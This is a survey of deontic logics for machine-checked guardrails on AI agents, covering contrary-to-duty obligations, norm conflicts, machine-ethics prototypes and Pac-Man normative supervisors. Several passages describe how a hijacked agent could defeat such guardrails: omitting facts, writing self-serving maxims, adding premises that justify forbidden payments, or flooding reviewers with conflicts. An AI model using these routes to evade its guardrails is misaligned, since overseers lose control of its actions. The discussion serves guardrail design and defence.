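The address case is a puzzle rather than a dilemma, because everybody agrees that the shop should now erase the data. It would be a dilemma if a court had ordered the shop to keep all records of Ana's order, including the address, until a lawsuit ends. The shop would then have a duty to erase the address and a duty to keep it. In the first case, a logic for guardrails should conclude that the shop must erase the data. In the second, it should at least not prove something unrelated, such as that the agent may empty the shop's bank account.

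### Duties with a condition built in

Dyadic deontic logic replaces O with a two-place operator, O(ψ/φ), which means that ψ ought to hold given φ. In Lennart Åqvist's system E, a relation ranks worlds as better or worse, and O(ψ/φ) is true if ψ holds in all the best worlds where φ holds. The address norms become O(L/⊤), O(¬E/L) and O(E/¬L), where ⊤ is a condition that is always true.

We can easily satisfy all of these together by ranking the possible worlds. At the top are worlds where the shop processes the address lawfully and keeps it, next are worlds where the shop processes the address unlawfully and erases it, and all others are at the bottom. The best worlds are then lawful, the shop keeps the address in the best lawful worlds, and it erases the address in the best unlawful ones. The actual world can be unlawful without contradicting these conditions. Benzmüller and colleagues embedded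 the system in Isabelle in about 30 lines. Nitpick found a model of their data case and a countermodel to the duty to kill Mary.

The drawback is that facts no longer trigger duties. We cannot derive the plain duty O E from O(E/¬L) and ¬L, because a plain duty describes the best worlds overall, and in those worlds the shop keeps the address. A guardrail therefore has to check what the agent ought to do given the facts, and it is not obvious which facts to include. O(E/¬L) does not imply O(E/¬L ∧ Ana paid by card), since the ranking might treat card payments differently. Isabelle confirmed that if the ranking is transitive, the duty still holds when a fact is added, as long as that fact is not forbidden under the original condition. Someone would still have to show that each fact the shop's database adds is not forbidden in this way.

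Adding the court order C gives us O(E/¬L) and O(¬E/C). The system derives neither duty for the case where both conditions hold. If we write both duties under the joint condition ¬L ∧ C, they are consistent, but only in models with no best world for that condition, and in those models everything is obligatory under it. Åqvist's stronger systems require every possible condition to have a best world, so the two duties contradict each other again.

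José Carmo and Andrew Jones designed a dyadic logic for contrary-to-duty cases. In *Faithful Semantical Embedding of a Dyadic Deontic Logic in HOL*, Benzmüller, Farjami and Parent (2018) proved that their embedding of this logic matches its original semantics. A model in this logic specifies which propositions are obligatory in each context. It also gives each world two sets of alternatives, those still open and a wider set of potential ones. The agent has an actual duty to do ψ if O(ψ/φ) holds, φ is true in every open alternative, and the agent can still either do ψ or fail to.

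This fits the address case well. The unlawful processing has already happened, so it is true in every open alternative, but the shop can still either erase the address or keep it. The shop therefore has an actual duty to erase it. If lawful processing was among the potential alternatives, the shop also has a "primary" duty to process the address lawfully, so the formalization still represents the breach.

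The court order is harder for this logic. Carmo and Jones let duties combine only if the agent can fulfil them together, which seems to rule out an explosion, since nobody can both erase an address and keep it. But the other conditions let one in. Let q be any action the agent could take whether or not it erases the address, such as emptying the shop's account:

1. The duty to erase implies a duty to erase or do q. (We narrow the context to situations where the agent erases exactly if it does q, and then widen it again. The conditions allow both moves.)
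2. The duty to keep implies a duty to keep or do q, for the same reason.
3. The agent can fulfil these two duties together, and doing q is the only way, so it has a duty to do q.

This derivation uses the conditions embedded in 2018. Bjørn Kjos-Hanssen identified a conflict between some of Carmo and Jones's conditions in a 2017 article, and Carmo and Jones published a revised logic in 2022. *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations* (2026) cites both works, along with Kjos-Hanssen's Lean repository on the subject. Anyone choosing this logic for a guardrail should start from the revision and test it on a dilemma before using it.

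### Norms as rules for deriving duties

Input/output logic, developed by David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre, starts from the observation that a norm is neither true nor false. It represents a norm as a pair (a, x), read "given a, it is obligatory that x". The logic takes facts as input and produces duties as output. The norms for Ana's address are (⊤, L), (L, ¬E) and (¬L, E), and the input is ¬L.

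The first and third pairs apply, so the output contains L and E, the duty to erase. The second pair, which would add a duty to keep, does not apply because L is not among the facts. The output contains L while the input contains ¬L, which marks a breach. Farjami embedded a version of this logic in Isabelle, where the provers confirmed the duty to erase and Nitpick found a countermodel to a duty to kill the boss. He applied the same test for breaches to two drunk drivers, who both breach the duty to drive carefully. Only the driver who hits a child also breaches the duty not to hurt the child.

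The result depends on whether duties may trigger further duties. In the "reusable" versions of the logic, the output L is fed back in as input. There it contradicts the fact ¬L, so every norm applies and the output contains everything. Yet a shop may well want chains of duties, for example so that a duty to notify a customer such as Ana creates a duty to keep a copy of the letter. Constrained versions of the logic solve the problem of contradictory input by setting norms aside until the output is consistent with the facts. For the address, this means setting aside (⊤, L), which the shop can no longer obey.

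Under the court order, the basic version outputs both E and ¬E, combines them, and so outputs everything. A constrained version finds two ways to restore consistency, one for each norm it could set aside. It can then either keep only the duties common to both or leave the choice to somebody else. Farjami's proposal drops the rule that combines duties, so it can output both "erase the address" and "keep the address" without deriving anything absurd. However, it also can't combine a duty to refund Ana and a duty to notify her into a single duty to do both, although Farjami shows how to add the combining rule back where it is safe.

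### Rules that can lose to other rules

Defeasible deontic logic handles conflict by letting one rule override another. A duty stands if an applicable rule supports it and every applicable rule against it is overridden by a stronger one. In the address case, the rule about keeping lawfully processed data doesn't apply, so the shop ought to erase the address. In the court-order case, the shop ought to keep the address if the order outranks the privacy rule. If nobody has ranked them, neither duty follows. Either way, the conflict doesn't affect unrelated duties.

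Checking proofs takes more care in defeasible deontic logic, however, because a new fact can cancel a conclusion. In classical logic, a proof remains valid when premises are added. A defeasible proof of the duty to erase has to show that no stronger rule applies, which requires a complete list of rules and facts. The trusted side has to supply this list, because an agent that could omit the court order could prove a duty to destroy evidence. LogiKEy's 2019 inventory of logics encoded in Isabelle includes standard deontic logic, both dyadic logics and two input/output operations, but no defeasible deontic logic.

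Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023), in *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, get a similar effect from answer set programming, in which a solver searches for sets of conclusions that satisfy a list of rules. They write each duty as a "weak constraint" with a weight and a level. The solver may violate these constraints at a cost, and it minimises the cost at the highest level first. In one of their examples, a parent has promised to meet a friend for dinner when her child needs to go to hospital. The promise has level 2 and the emergency level 3, so the only solution contains the duty to help the child. (They also tried the method on a version of Pac-Man with ethical rules.)

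Hatschka and colleagues warn against writing a contrary-to-duty obligation as an exception. In their example, a holiday cottage must have no fence, but if there is one it must be white, and a cottage by the sea may have a fence. The seaside rule is an exception because it lifts the ban. The white-fence rule is a contrary-to-duty obligation, since painting a forbidden fence white doesn't undo the breach. If the shop confuses the two and enters "unless you erase the data afterwards" as an exception to the requirement of lawful processing, the agent can harvest addresses without consent, use them and delete them with no violation recorded.

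The simplest schemes don't rank individual norms. A prohibition or an unmet requirement always beats a permission, as with LeanGuard's permits, requirements and forbids. Like the MayRefund rule, such a scheme needs only ordinary predicates, so anyone can define it in Isabelle or Lean, and it never gives contradictory verdicts. But it only judges actions that the agent proposes. A permission to erase unlawfully processed data lets the agent erase Ana's address, but the address stays if the agent never proposes erasing it. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), which presents a policy system for agents called AgenticRei, criticizes the policy engines OPA and Cedar on this point because they have neither obligations nor dispensations that waive obligations.

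Such a scheme also makes the outcome of a dilemma depend on arbitrary choices of wording. If the shop records the court order as "do not erase these records", the prohibition takes precedence and the address stays. If it records the order as "these records may be kept", nothing blocks the erasure.

### Looking for conflicts before deployment

The usual test for consistency is to give the norms to Nitpick and ask for a model, a situation where all of them hold. The first three sentences about Ana's address pass this test because they all hold in a model with a single world, which counts as ideal and where the shop processes the address lawfully and keeps it. Adding the fourth sentence, which states a fact rather than a norm, leaves no model.

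A model of the norms shows that at least one situation is free of conflict, but the shop needs every situation that can arise to be free of conflict. Repeating the test with each foreseeable breach assumed, as with the fraud rules, catches the address case. But the court order creates a conflict only in combination with unlawful processing, so finding that conflict requires testing combinations of facts, and 20 yes-or-no facts already have more than a million combinations.

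A better method is to let Nitpick choose the facts, by having it search for any situation in which the rules produce both a duty to do something and a duty not to do it. The rules must be written in a logic that can express such a conflict without contradiction, as input/output logic can. Nitpick could then return "unlawfully processed, under court order" as an example. The engineer specifies which duty takes priority and runs the search again. When it finds no more conflicts, she can try to prove that none are possible, which would cover all million combinations at once. The theorem would cover only the rules and kinds of fact in the file, though. If the shop has never received a court order before, nobody will have written a predicate for one, and the theorem won't cover it.

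The meaning of a passed test also depends on the logic. Benzmüller and colleagues point out that Op and O¬p are consistent with each other in any logic designed to tolerate conflicts, so finding a model in such a logic does not rule out a dilemma. A model can also satisfy duties trivially. When Farjami encoded Chisholm's story in Åqvist's system, Nitpick's first model had no best worlds, either overall or among those where the man stays at home. The duty to go and the duty not to tell held only because there was no best world to violate them. Farjami then assumed that all four combinations of going and telling are possible and that every possible condition has a best world. Nitpick then found a sensible model, in which the best world is the one where the man goes and tells his neighbours.

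### Norms that change while the agent is working

All these tests assume that the rules are fixed, but customers and managers keep giving new instructions. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2026) describes a user, Karli, who tells an agent "Do not share my medical records", later allows it to tell her husband about her prescriptions, and then requires it to share her health conditions with her children. The paper's system stores each instruction with its context, the behaviour it covers and the time. Before the agent carries out a plan, it has to prove that the person concerned currently permits it. Without such a proof, the system treats the plan as forbidden, at least for sensitive matters such as private data.

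The rules for conflicts lean towards caution. A permission creates an exception to an earlier, broader prohibition, so Karli's husband can learn about her prescriptions. A prohibition cancels any earlier permission that falls within it. If a prohibition is narrower than a permission, or the two only partly overlap, the prohibition takes precedence wherever both apply, regardless of which came first. Olson and colleagues prove that these rules never make the same behaviour both permitted and forbidden. *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (2024), an earlier paper from the group, also gives precedence to the later of two directly conflicting norms, but it makes no default assumption about matters that no instruction covers.

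The researchers tested the rules in a chatbot, SocialBot, on 1,536 synthetic dialogues. In one, Plato says he likes juice and soda, forbids sharing his drink preferences with Socrates, and then allows his preferences about juice to be shared. When Socrates asks what Plato likes, the correct answer is "I can't say", because the permission doesn't mention Socrates and the prohibition covers more than juice. SocialBot answered all 1,536 questions correctly. This is good evidence that the program follows its rules, but the researchers wrote the expected answers themselves and the only action was sharing a preference, so it is weak evidence that people want those rules.

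The system treats duties as permissions, so Karli's "you must share" becomes "you may share", and the system would never prompt the shop to erase Ana's address. It also checks permission only once, before a plan's actions begin. If Karli changes her mind halfway through a long plan, the remaining steps go ahead unless each has its own check. Since a later instruction can override an earlier one, the system must also track who gave each instruction. SocialBot keeps each user's instructions separate, so Socrates cannot give permission in Plato's name. An agent that reads email would need to keep text from strangers separate in the same way.

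### Who should rank the norms

Every repair that settles the court order requires a decision about which duty is stronger. Hatschka and colleagues leave this to the designer. She states which duties outrank which, and a simple procedure turns her list into levels, provided that it contains no cycles. This helps security because she can test the ranking before deployment, and nothing the agent reads can change it. Hatschka and colleagues also allow weights, so that several small duties can together outweigh a larger one on the same level where that seems right. Weights are riskier because an attacker who can create small duties, say by opening hundreds of trivial complaints, could use them to outweigh an important one. Placing the important duty on a higher level prevents this, because no number of breaches on a lower level outweighs one on a higher level.

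Other recent proposals also rely on the designer. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) adds rules to its calculi so that the conclusions in certain problem cases match our intuitions. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (2026) has the agent choose the action whose violations are least severe. It also lets the norms depend on what agents believe, though a guardrail would again have to start from the shop's records.

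The main argument for general principles is that a designer cannot rank duties she did not foresee. "The later rule wins" and "the more specific rule wins" apply to any pair of norms, including ones added later. But these principles can conflict. Suppose Karli first says that the agent must share her health conditions with her children, and then says "Do not share my medical records". Olson and colleagues let the later instruction win, so the agent tells the children nothing. The legal maxim that a later general law does not repeal an earlier specific one supports the opposite result. For privacy, withholding the information is probably right, since the agent can still share it later but cannot take it back once shared. In other cases a principle gives no answer. Specificity, for example, cannot settle a conflict between an order to keep the records of one purchase and a rule about unlawfully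 processed data, because neither is more specific than the other. AgenticRei records its conflict rules as named "meta-policies", so people can at least inspect and change them.

The case for asking a person goes back to the philosopher W. D. Ross, whom Farjami quotes. Ross thought that we can be certain of general principles of duty but not of what to do when they conflict, and that "whether we do it or not we are taking a moral risk". On that view, a ranking written in advance only hides who took the risk without removing it. But people are slow, and the parent whose child needs a hospital can't wait for a reviewer. An attacker could also trigger so many conflicts that the reviewer starts approving cases without reading them.

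These approaches can be combined. The designer can rank the conflicts that Nitpick finds, and a person can decide the rest, as long as the guardrail has a safe default in the meantime. For Ana's address, the default should be to keep it and block all other use, because erasing evidence is irreversible. The shop is still in breach while its lawyer decides, because the GDPR requires it to erase the data without delay.

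## What machine-ethics prototypes have shown

Researchers in machine ethics, which tries to give computers some capacity for moral judgment, have been writing moral principles into theorem provers since at least 2005. The most ambitious prototypes formalize a whole principle, such as Kant's, but they have been applied to only a few cases that their designers wrote by hand, and none has controlled an agent. The prototype that did control an agent, over thousands of games of Pac-Man, enforces much simpler rules and doesn't use a proof assistant.

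### Moral principles on hand-built cases

Konstantine Arkoudas, Selmer Bringsjord and Paul Bello described an early system in *Toward Ethical Robots via Mechanized Deontic Logic* (2005). They used a proof system called Athena to encode the philosopher John Horty's logic of what agents ought to do. They proposed that machine-checked proofs could establish that a robot's action is permissible and, once translated into English, explain why. They illustrated this with an example proof rather than a working robot. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, count the group's 2006 follow-up among the systems that still have trouble with contrary-to-duty obligations.

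Bringsjord's group later moved to the deontic cognitive event calculus, which has operators for belief and intention as well as obligation. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, used it to formalize an old principle about actions that do both good and harm. An action passes if it meets these conditions:

1. It is not forbidden.
2. Its good effects outweigh its bad effects by more than a set margin.
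3. The agent intends at least one of the good effects and none of the bad ones.
4. No bad effect is a means to a good one.
5. The agent would rather not be in a situation that calls for the action.

The formal version leaves out the last condition because it requires reasoning about what the agent would prefer if things were different, which is hard to automate.

Suppose the shop's agent freezes all refunds for an hour to stop a fraud, and Ana gets her money late. The delay is a side effect. If the agent instead cancels Ana's refund to make up for the stolen money, her loss is the means of recovering it, so the action fails the fourth condition.

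To tell whether a harm is a means to a good effect or only a side effect, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord delete every background statement that mentions the things involved in the harm. If the good effect no longer comes about, the harm was a means. They tried this on two versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill two people. In one version, the agent can switch the trolley to a side track, where it will kill a third person. Switching still saves the two when the statements about the third person are deleted, so the death is a side effect and the action passes the test. In the other version, the agent can push the third person in front of the trolley. Without that person, nothing stops the trolley, so the action fails. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord concede that the test is cruder than these cases suggest. If the harm is "hitting the window with a bat", the test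 deletes the statements about the window as well as those about the bat.

The tests covered only the two trolley cases. Just under 40 formulas described each case, including the tracks, the positions of the people, a value of −1 for each death, and the agent's duty to save the two people. The simulation and the proofs took less than three seconds per case. The prover, ShadowProver, found the difference between the cases without help, but only after people had specified everything that would be uncertain in real life, including who would die.

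Two of the published formulas don't match their descriptions. The formula for the first condition has an extra negation, so an action fails the condition if the background proves that the agent has no duty to refrain from it. The formula for "means" keeps the statements about the things involved in the harm and deletes the rest. The program gave the expected verdicts, so the code is presumably right. But these mistakes are easy to make, and a prover given the printed formulas would have validly derived wrong conclusions from them.

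The third condition makes the doctrine difficult to use in a guardrail, because the guardrail needs access to the agent's intentions. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagine two self-driving cars that each hit a dog to avoid a person, one of which has learned to like killing dogs. Their actions and the consequences are identical, but only the car that doesn't intend to kill the dog complies. A guardrail can read the explicit goal of a classical planner, but a system that only takes inputs and produces actions has no such goal. If we ask that system for its intentions, we rely on its honesty, which the guardrail was supposed to avoid with a language model that may have been hijacked. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord only sketch how to connect their checker to a classical planner and to a modified POMDP, a model of decisions under incomplete information, and they concede that they have little to offer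 on agents that learn.

They defend the doctrine by citing experiments by Marc Hauser and others, in which people's choices in such dilemmas followed it whatever their ethical views or background. But they also cite a study by Bertram Malle and others in which people judged a robot differently from a human in the same kind of situation, so it isn't clear that a machine should copy the standard people apply to each other.

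The two groups also disagree about whether the calculus is safe. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord say that its two-place obligation operator blocks the standard contradictions of deontic logic. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller, in *Normative Reasoning with Expressive Logic Combinations* (2020), warn that applying this and similar systems to a complex theory would require simplifications that could lead to dangerous behaviour in contrary-to-duty cases. Neither group tested the other's system on such a case.

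### Premises and facts that somebody has to add

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller's prototype is an Isabelle formalization of Alan Gewirth's argument for a right to freedom and well-being. The argument starts from an agent's point of view. I act for some purpose, so I regard that purpose as good. I need freedom and well-being for any purpose, so I must regard them as necessary goods. I therefore have a right to them. Every other agent can reason the same way, so they have this right too.

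To make this valid, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller had to add premises that Gewirth had not stated:

- If an agent necessarily regards something as good, and it is possible, then it ought to be so.
- Somebody interferes with a state of affairs exactly when that state is no longer possible.
- If something ought to be so, it ought to be possible.

With these in place, Isabelle checks the whole proof in under a second on an ordinary laptop. Nitpick also found a model of the axioms, but the model contains only one person, so it is a weak test of a theory about what people owe each other.

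The best argument for this kind of work is that it uncovers hidden premises. Gewirth meant to derive morality from non-moral considerations. In the formal version of his argument, we can identify the premise that turns "I regard this as good" into "this ought to be so", so anyone who distrusts the argument knows which premise to examine.

In 2014, Kornai suggested limiting advanced AI systems with Gewirth's principle. A system that recognizes itself and humans as agents would have to respect human rights or contradict itself, so the safeguard would be mathematical. But only a system that accepts the added premises faces this contradiction. A system can consistently value its own freedom and deny that any obligation follows from this.

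The premise about interference would cause problems in a guardrail. If an illness makes somebody's well-being impossible, the premise implies that some individual is interfering with it. Yet an action doesn't count as interference if it leaves the victim any possible way to keep their freedom and well-being. An agent could empty Ana's bank account and pass the check as long as she might still recover. The premise is adequate for Gewirth's proof, which doesn't depend on borderline cases, but a guardrail would mostly handle such cases.

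Fuenmayor and Benzmüller wanted to show that Isabelle can handle an ethical theory without trivializing it, and they planned to try the encoding in virtual agents. They don't defend Gewirth's theory or Kornai's proposal. *Safety without alignment* (2023) takes up Kornai's proposal and cites their proof. Its design lets a sandboxed AI system use theorem provers but no other external tools. This is a reasonable precaution for experiments, but such a system can't, for example, pay a refund, so nobody has to work out whether a particular payment respects anyone's rights.

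*Automated Kantian Ethics* (Singh, 2022) comes closer to judging particular actions. Kant held that we should act only on principles we could will everyone to follow. Singh writes such a principle, called a maxim, as a triple (C, A, G), meaning "in circumstances C, do A to achieve G". An axiom prohibits any maxim that would no longer achieve its goal if everyone acted on it. For example, "when short of cash, falsely promise to repay a loan to get easy money" is prohibited because lenders would stop lending. The formalization adds about 100 lines to the Isabelle embedding of Carmo and Jones's logic.

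Singh wrote eight tests, such as whether the system can prohibit killing as well as lying. The base logic alone passed none, an earlier formalization by Moshe Kroy passed two, and Singh's passed all eight. Since Singh used the tests during development, the result shows that the system meets its designer's expectations, not how it performs on new cases. One test requires that duties never contradict each other. Philosophers may want this requirement, but it would make the rules contradictory if the shop entered both its duty to erase Ana's address and a court's order to keep it.

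The system then judged three cases: lying, joking, and lying to a murderer who asks where his victim is. Each required some common-sense facts. For lying, Singh supplied the fact that if everybody utters the same falsehood, nobody believes it. Lying works only if the lie is believed, which isn't true of joking, so the system should judge lying prohibited and joking permissible. For the third case, Singh assumed that the murderer believes what he is told, that people don't believe what they take to be a lie, and that people notice when everybody follows a maxim. Singh rightly calls most of these facts uncontroversial. The paper gives no running times.

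Singh also reports a discovery. The axiom led to a contradiction when it covered maxims such as "when I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to eat breakfast". Singh therefore restricted it to "well-formed" maxims, whose circumstances don't already contain the act or the goal. The published condition for a maxim and an agent s is:

∀w. (¬(C → G) ∧ ¬(C → A s)) w

This is much stronger than the English description. The arrow is the ordinary "if … then", so ¬(C → G) is true at a world only if C is true there and G is false. A maxim is therefore well-formed only if, in every world, the circumstances hold, the goal is not achieved and the agent does not act. This has a surprising consequence:

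1. To will a maxim is to act on it whenever its circumstances hold. The agent never does so, and so doesn't will the maxim.
2. It is therefore never the case that everybody wills the maxim.
3. "If everybody willed it, it would be ineffective" is then true for a trivial reason.
4. The axiom prohibits the maxim, whatever it is about.

Under the printed definitions, then, every well-formed maxim is prohibited, including maxims about jokes. Yet Isabelle accepted a proof that joking on a well-formed maxim is permissible. If "permissible" excludes "prohibited", this can happen only if the proof's assumptions contradict the axiom, in which case anything could be proved. Singh notes that the murderer proof did not use the common-sense assumptions, which fits this explanation.

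Isabelle worked correctly here. Singh used Nitpick to confirm that the axiom has a model, but that check doesn't cover the extra assumptions in each case. Running Nitpick on those as well would probably have revealed the problem. Requiring only that C can hold without G and without the act looks like a simple repair, but all the tests and cases would then need to be rerun.

Singh argues for using a proof assistant mainly because it makes judgments explainable. Isabelle can list the facts behind a verdict. Delphi, a neural network trained on human moral judgments, once judged genocide acceptable if it made everybody happy, and nobody could trace that verdict to a stated theory. The problem with well-formed maxims strengthens Singh's argument, because a reader can find the faulty line in his system by hand.

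Singh says the system is not yet ready for deployment, mainly because someone has to turn a real situation into a maxim. In one of the paper's examples, a military drone considers bombing a weapons factory next to a hospital, and the verdict may depend on whether the maxim mentions the hospital. The choice of which circumstances to include is also open to abuse. The maxim "lie for money only if your name is John Doe" passes Kant's test, because too few people have that name for their lies to destroy trust. A hijacked agent that could write its own maxims would choose ones like this.

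### Rules in a control loop

Pac-Man avoids most of these difficulties. The program can read every fact from the game, and there are only five possible moves. The player collects pellets in a maze and avoids ghosts, but can eat the ghosts for extra points after eating a "power pellet". Researchers add a rule against eating some or all of the ghosts, so that the agent gives up points by obeying.

Emery Neufeld and colleagues built a "normative supervisor" for this game in 2021. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld 2022) describes how it works. Before each move, the supervisor translates the positions on the board into facts and combines them with the rules in defeasible deontic logic. A prover called SPINdle then derives which moves are forbidden, and the agent picks the move it rates highest from the rest. If every move breaks a rule, the supervisor recommends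 those that do the least damage. SPINdle has no small kernel to recheck its conclusions, so users have to trust the whole program.

Hatschka and colleagues replaced SPINdle with their answer-set encoding and compared the two over 1,000 games. The times appear to be for a whole game, so a single judgment took a small fraction of them:

| Rule | Supervisor | Games won | Average score | Blue / orange ghosts eaten per game | Average time |
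|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat no ghosts | SPINdle | 90.7% | 1,210 | 0.023 / 0.020 | 10.1 s |
| Eat no ghosts | Answer set | 91.2% | 1,217 | 0.013 / 0.018 | 6.7 s |
| Don't eat the blue ghost | SPINdle | 94.0% | 1,414 | 0.010 / 0.790 | 9.8 s |
| Don't eat the blue ghost | Answer set | 90.6% | 1,366 | 0.001 / 0.788 | 6.5 s |

Both supervisors nearly eliminated violations. The answer-set version was about a third faster and let Pac-Man eat fewer forbidden ghosts, but it won fewer games under the second rule. Hatschka and colleagues think this is because it lets Pac-Man lose rather than eat the blue ghost. They also tried a more complicated set of rules, which took no longer to check. Under these rules, Pac-Man may eat orange ghosts once he has eaten any ghost and must pause for a move after each one.

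The provers don't seem to have caused the remaining violations. Sometimes two ghosts corner Pac-Man and he has to eat one. In other games, Pac-Man and a ghost reach a power pellet at the same moment, and he eats the pellet and then the ghost. The encoded rule forbids moves towards ghosts that are already vulnerable, and this ghost wasn't vulnerable when he moved. "Don't eat ghosts" is a rule about outcomes, and somebody had to translate it into a rule about moves. Hatschka and colleagues had to work through the possible positions of a ghost relative to Pac-Man, and they concede that even simple obligations can need many constraints. The translation is harder for a shop's agent, because no list of positions covers all the ways to mislead a customer.

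Neufeld's experiments also show how much a guardrail can cost. They used a tiny maze with one ghost. The rule required Pac-Man to be benevolent, with further rules stating that eating a person is not benevolent and that the blue ghost counts as a person. One agent trained only to score points. Others also received a penalty in training whenever SPINdle proved that a move was forbidden. Neufeld then ran 1,000 test games with each agent, with and without the supervisor:

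| Training | Supervisor in test games | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points only | Off | 68.5% | 442 | 0.851 |
| Points only | On | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
| Points and penalties | Off | 82.0% | 434 | 0.142 |
| Points and penalties | On | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 |

The supervisor stopped the first agent from eating ghosts, but the agent's average score fell sharply. The agent kept following a plan that depended on eating the ghost and had no alternative when the supervisor blocked it. Neufeld compares this to a car that drives up to a private road and has to turn back, when it could have chosen another route at the start. Training with penalties alone kept the score up, but the agent still ate one ghost in every seven games. Combining penalties with the supervisor worked best. The agent then ate only one ghost in 1,000 games, in one of those collisions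 at the power pellet.

This suggests that the shop should tell the agent about the confirmation rule as well as enforce it. Otherwise the agent may promise Ana an immediate refund and then be blocked from paying it at the last step. The result comes from a 5 × 3 grid and a simple learning method, so the mechanism should carry over to language models, but the size of the effect may not.

The penalties have a weakness with contrary-to-duty obligations. Suppose an agent ought to do *a* and, failing that, ought to do *b*. In Neufeld's system, the strict rule that only one action is possible at a time turns the duty to do *a* into a prohibition on everything else. The agent gets the same penalty for *b* as for any other alternative, so it has no reason to prefer *b*. Neufeld suggests penalties that depend on how many norms an action violates, but leaves open whether an agent could learn from them.

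### Letting a language model supply the premises

In the Isabelle prototypes, people wrote every premise by hand. The study by Farjami and colleagues, published in January 2026, gave much of this work to language models, which could revise an explanation when Isabelle rejected it. Standard deontic logic did best overall, but the ranking changes when we look only at the 47 problems from bioethics:

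| Logic | All 103 problems: GPT-4o / DeepSeek | Bioethics: GPT-4o / DeepSeek | Average solving time with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order logic | 39.8% / 42.7% | 12.8% / 14.9% | 104 s |
| Standard deontic logic | 77.7% / 76.7% | 76.6% / 68.1% | 59 s |
| Åqvist's dyadic logic | 51.5% / 60.2% | 38.3% / 53.2% | 65 s |
| Carmo and Jones's dyadic logic | 74.8% / 61.2% | 83.0% / 66.0% | 50 s |

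On bioethics, GPT-4o did best with Carmo and Jones's logic, though only by three problems over standard deontic logic. First-order logic did very badly there. A model using it could state that a fact "is a reason for" an action, but the logic did not connect reasons to obligations, so the model had to add the connection itself and often failed to do so. The times are averages over successful attempts only. They would be acceptable for someone drafting rules, but a customer waiting for a refund would notice the delay.

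In the case of the feverish patient who refuses treatment, the premises state that we should respect autonomy and that promoting well-being is good, but they do not rank the two. Only Carmo and Jones's logic led to a completed proof. To complete it, GPT-4o added the premise that when a refusal is not autonomous, the obligation to provide life-saving treatment takes precedence. Most doctors would probably agree with this premise, but it decides the case, and Isabelle confirmed only that the conclusion follows from it.

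The same freedom would defeat the purpose of a guardrail, because a hijacked agent could add that the duty to help an upset customer takes precedence over the duty to get confirmation, and then prove that it ought to pay. The success rates also don't measure how often the models could have proved the opposite verdict in Isabelle by adding a different sentence. Farjami and colleagues say they are studying how explanations work and make no claim about the right answer to any case. The method is useful for that purpose because it brings out the unstated premise in an argument, as Isabelle did with Gewirth, and takes about a minute. A person can then decide whether to accept the premise.

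GRACE, an architecture for controlling agents, leaves that decision to an outside authority. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) divides the system into three parts. A moral module works out which types of action are permissible, the agent chooses a specific action, and a guard checks that the action belongs to a permissible type. The moral module uses Horty's default logic, in which facts count as reasons for actions and some reasons outrank others. A "moral advisor", such as a committee or a human overseer, can object to an action, name the type of action it expected and give a reason. The moral module then adds a new rule that links the reason to the expected type of action.

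Jahn and colleagues give the example of a hypothetical AI therapist whose initial rules are to protect private data and follow the patient's explicit wishes. A patient writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. The therapist does nothing because the patient's location is private and no other rule applies. The advisor objects that it should have reported the risk, so the module adds a rule to report foreseeable harm and ranks it above privacy. Jahn and colleagues use the example to show that the system can learn from a correction with a stated reason, but the correction can come too late to help the first patient.

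A second patient sends the same message but also asks the agent not to intervene. The duty to report outranks privacy, but nobody has ranked it against the patient's wishes. The module therefore classifies both options as permissible and leaves the choice to the agent, which can estimate how serious the risk is. If the agent decides to call, the guard checks whether the number belongs to an emergency service.

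The division of labour lets the guard and the moral module work with an agent of almost any design, and it lets people read, dispute and change the rules. Jahn and colleagues are surely right that a fixed list of rules, like the one in the Pac-Man supervisor, can't anticipate everything a therapist will hear. But their solution leaves the hardest decision in the example to the model that GRACE was built to control. A safer design would give unranked conflicts a default, such as alerting a human immediately whenever somebody's life may be at risk.

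The paper contains no experiments. It refers to two proof-of-concept programs, one for reinforcement learning and one for language models, and the group is building a full implementation. They plan to measure how much performance agents lose, how reliably agents follow the rules in new situations, and whether real overseers can give usable advice. The guard will probably be the hardest part to evaluate, because it has to detect that dialling a certain number counts as reporting a risk, or that a certain sentence discloses a location. Establishing this takes a description of what the agent's words and actions do in the world, which logic alone cannot supply.

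## What can be decided automatically, and how long it takes

Suppose the shop has described what its agent's actions do, and a refund request comes in. Ideally, a program would read the rules and the request and always stop with the right yes-or-no answer. Logicians call a type of question decidable if such a program exists. Whether one exists for the shop's questions, and how long it would take to answer, depends largely on what the rule language can express.

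### What each addition to the logic costs

A conclusion follows from a set of rules if no situation makes the rules true and the conclusion false. A program can test this by searching for such a situation, as Nitpick does. In propositional logics of knowledge and obligation, which have no variables for customers or orders, the search is finite. According to *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief* (2015), any formula about knowledge that has a model has one with at most 2ⁿ worlds, where n is the formula's length. If none of these is such a situation, the conclusion follows. But checking them all can take a very long time, because the largest models for a formula of length 30 have about a billion worlds.

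Complexity theorists classify decidable questions by how the time or memory they need in the worst case grows with the size of the input. In linear time, twice as many rules take about twice as long. A question is in P if the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. It is in NP if every "yes" has evidence that a program can check within such a time, even if finding the evidence is hard. PSPACE limits memory to a fixed power of the size but lets the time grow exponentially, and EXPTIME limits only the time, which may grow exponentially. Each class contains the ones before it, and the hardest questions in a class are called "complete" for it. It has been proven that no method can solve EXPTIME-complete questions within the time limit of P. For NP-complete and PSPACE-complete questions, no known method is fast in every case.

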